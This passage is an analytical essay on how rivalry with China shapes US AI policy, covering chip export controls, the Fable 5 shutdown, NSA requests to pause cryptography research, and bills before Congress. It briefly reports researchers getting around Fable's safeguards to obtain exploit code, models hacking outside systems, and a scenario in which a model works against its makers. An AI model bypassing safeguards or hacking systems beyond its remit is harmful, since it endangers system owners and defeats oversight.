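Newer defence budgets are larger, but much of the money pays for using AI. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, nearly three times the value of the four contracts. Palantir could spend all of it on better targeting software without improving the language models that Maven relies on. The $46 billion requested for computing infrastructure is more significant. That is 23% of $200 billion, enough to make the Pentagon a major buyer of the computers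 that AI companies need. But Congress is unlikely to pass the bill that contains it. The Pentagon might also use the computers mainly to run existing models, since its AI chief already worries about having too little computing power to run them.

Intelligence agencies keep most of their AI spending secret, but it would have to reach $20 billion a year to equal even a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the companies spend.

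In China the state steers the industry more, but commercial companies still build the best models, and many of the PLA's requests for AI have small budgets. The Chinese government may have a large influence on AI research even if the armed forces have little.

Going by the published figures, defence is a minor customer of the leading AI companies. Anthropic expected its dispute with the Pentagon to cost it many times the value of its defence contract, because other customers would leave too. The government influences AI companies far more through what it permits and forbids than through what it buys.

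### "Beating China" as a reason for policy

President Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place". He and his officials have used this argument to support a wide range of policies, most of which also make money for American companies, so it is hard to tell which motive mattered. Cases where rivalry and commercial interest call for different policies are the most informative.

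Rivalry with China and commercial demand both favour building data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centres and the power lines and plants that serve them, and to offer sites on federal land, including military bases. That November he launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build an AI research platform from its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. His order described a race for technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. AI companies would have wanted faster permits and more land even if China had no AI industry.

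These orders also don't address local opposition to new data centres, which is common in many places and comes from both parties. Trump apparently didn't expect the race with China to persuade residents by itself. According to Rugaber and colleagues, he said in September 2026 that technology executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. He also suggested that continued opposition would force data centres "to go overseas or other locations".

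Exports are a similar case. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gives national security as one reason for helping American companies sell AI abroad. The White House wanted to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. Neither side has to give anything up, because the government gains influence when the companies gain foreign customers.

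Chips for China are different, because every sale the government blocks costs an American company money. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Bresnick thinks the controls have held Chinese AI back to some degree. Here fear of a rival overrode commercial interest, at least for a while. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia could sell there before. His administration also chose not to enforce a January 2025 rule that would have extended export controls to the weights of AI models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

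Supporters of chip sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but "beating China" does not explain the decision to sell a chip if it could equally justify refusing to sell it. A government that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have eased its rival's main shortage in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### Opposition to AI rules

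The China argument has had mixed success against regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, although its supporters had warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Trump then acted without Congress by having the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. Companies that dislike complying with differing state laws benefit from this effort whether or not it affects China.

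A federal order from June 2026 offers better evidence of who influenced the policy. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had prepared to sign it in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* attributes the President's change of heart to calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and others in the technology industry. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that officials had cut the proposed review period for new models from 90 days to 30, which helped persuade him to sign.

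In the final text of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to need special attention. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The order specifies that none of this authorises the government to require licences.

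The order invokes American dominance, but the reported pressure to weaken it came from industry. Rivalry with China probably made the companies' case easier to accept, since a president who believes he is in a race will listen to warnings about delay. But the companies had enough reason to make those calls even without that rivalry.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed that voluntary order, his government imposed one of the strongest restrictions it has placed on an AI company. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the public. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched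 both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown calls the Commerce Department's action unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. One legal ground for the action was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreign national, including citizens of American allies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

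Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls were prompted by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that when it repeated the test, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so it had an interest in this result. If the result is right, a Chinese model could already supply everything in Amazon's report, so the controls did not keep any of it from China.

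The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. It also promised the government early access to future models and a large amount of computing power for testing them. Another developer had meanwhile agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models to a small group of partners first. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic may be part of the reason the government gave Anthropic an order instead of a request.

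Fear of a rival had therefore stopped the public from using one of the most capable AI models for more than two weeks. The restriction may also have slowed research. The AI Futures Project expects research to accelerate partly because nothing in particular stops AI companies from using their latest models in it. But the June letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the government did not exempt them for Mythos until 26 June. If those employees could not use the company's best model for two weeks, the controls slowed the AI-assisted research that the forecasters think will matter most. Two weeks is too short to have had much effect, but a longer order of the same kind could.

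### How AI knowledge spreads

Narayanan objects that the arms-race framing misrepresents how AI knowledge spreads. A government can guard its enriched uranium, but AI methods spread through research papers, models that anyone can download and researchers who change jobs. He and Kapoor wrote in their Knight Institute essay that the technical knowledge needed to build capable models was already widespread. On this view, a country that spends heavily to be first gains only a short lead, and would do better to spread the technology widely, as Ding recommends.

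Several cases fit this objection. Russia builds AI drones with downloadable models from the United States and China. The forecasters themselves found that the gap between the top American companies had shrunk to two months or less. If Anthropic's tests are right, the hacking skill that alarmed the Commerce Department had already spread to a Chinese competitor.

However, AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret, and governments can stop chips at a border. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI soon does most AI research. So the value of winning the race depends on whether AI research is about to speed up dramatically, an older disagreement that facts about China can't settle.

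The objection is also about whether governments should race, and they may race anyway. Politicians who believe a lead will last could fund research and resist regulation for years before discovering that it doesn't.

### The NSA and code-breaking

At the end of 2026 the government began to worry about the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. The Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

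The *New York Times* had reported a similar request on 3 December. According to its account, as summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the work and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

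In a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

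Rivalry was used to argue both for limiting the work and for continuing it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Continuing the research could let defenders learn of the weaknesses first.

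Which argument is better depends on how soon an adversary could make the same discoveries without stealing them. Two American companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third company with similar models could too. A Chinese company with worse chips might take longer, and stolen results would then save it time. Even a temporary pause would be useful if it lasted until banks and governments had moved their systems to the new encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and don't share these weaknesses. They would then be protected even if China eventually found everything. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

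A pause on cryptography would probably do little to slow capability growth in general. The companies found the weaknesses while testing what unreleased models could do. If the skill came from general improvement at mathematics, the next model would be better at breaking codes even if nobody had worked on code-breaking. To prevent that, the NSA would have to ask the companies to stop making their models better at mathematics, and nobody has reported such a request.

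VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government has been privately exercising the kind of power that Trump's June order disclaims. But he doesn't name the models, and outsiders can't tell whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether they affected research as well as release.

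Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees this work and the NSA. In October Trump also chose him to lead a task force on AI, or "super intelligence", as Trump prefers to call it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the group would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Emil Michael of the Pentagon is also a member. Officials with these duties are likely to favour restrictions that keep a discovery from China over restrictions that would prevent the discovery.

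### Chinese models and bills in Congress

A report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026 shows the same preference. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

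Such a ban would slow diffusion where it applied, because some contractors would have to replace a tool they already use with a more expensive one. It would not slow capability growth, and the chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, which could speed that growth. In this case, rivalry would restrict the use of AI while encouraging its development, the reverse of what people usually mean when they say that competition overrides caution.

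Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

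That last power is the only one of these that directly addresses capability growth. A company that cannot release a dangerous model can still use it to build the next one, unless the regulator's powers extend to use inside the company. None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. Companies might have automated AI research by then, if the forecasters' dates are right. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has said he will "never stifle the growth" of AI.

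### Capability growth through public alarm

In *AI 2027*, officials fear losing to China, so they keep the research going after the public learns that a model may be working against its makers. The events of September 2026 partly tested that prediction.

AI companies had disclosed a series of hacking incidents, and Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI asked the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump refused two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". *Why Trump will not yield to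 an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains the refusal mainly by his view of AI as a competition with China.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The accord leaves open the possibility that the steps will one day become law, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

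The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, close to what Qi proposed. Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further. "Because we're leading," he said. "Why would I want to do anything?" The fictional president in *AI 2027* gives almost the same answer when China offers concessions in return for a pause.

The forecasters have been right about the outcome so far, but less right about who would want to stop. In their scenario the company's leaders mostly argue for continuing, whereas in September several real company leaders asked for a slowdown and the President turned them down. They risked little by asking, because they wanted everybody to slow down together. OpenAI launched a range of new products on the day of the accord, including a personal assistant, and was still raising billions. But it had halted the release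 of a new model over safety concerns the day before, and Altman said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

This result may have been possible without rivalry with China. Trump also praised AI for economic growth, and investment in data centres had lifted the stock market. American companies that are only weeks apart in development have reason to fear each other whatever China does. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" can reduce the danger, and he was talking about competition between AI developers. But fear of China gave Trump a reason to refuse the coordinated slowdown that could have relieved those companies' fear of each other.

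In 2026, the government restricted Fable within days of its release, after Amazon showed that people could get hacking help from the model. But when OpenAI's own models hacked outside systems that year, the White House responded mainly with a voluntary accord. Officials with a rival in mind seem to act much faster on what an enemy could do with a model than on what the model might do by itself. The forecasters fear the latter danger most, and their prediction currently looks strongest there.
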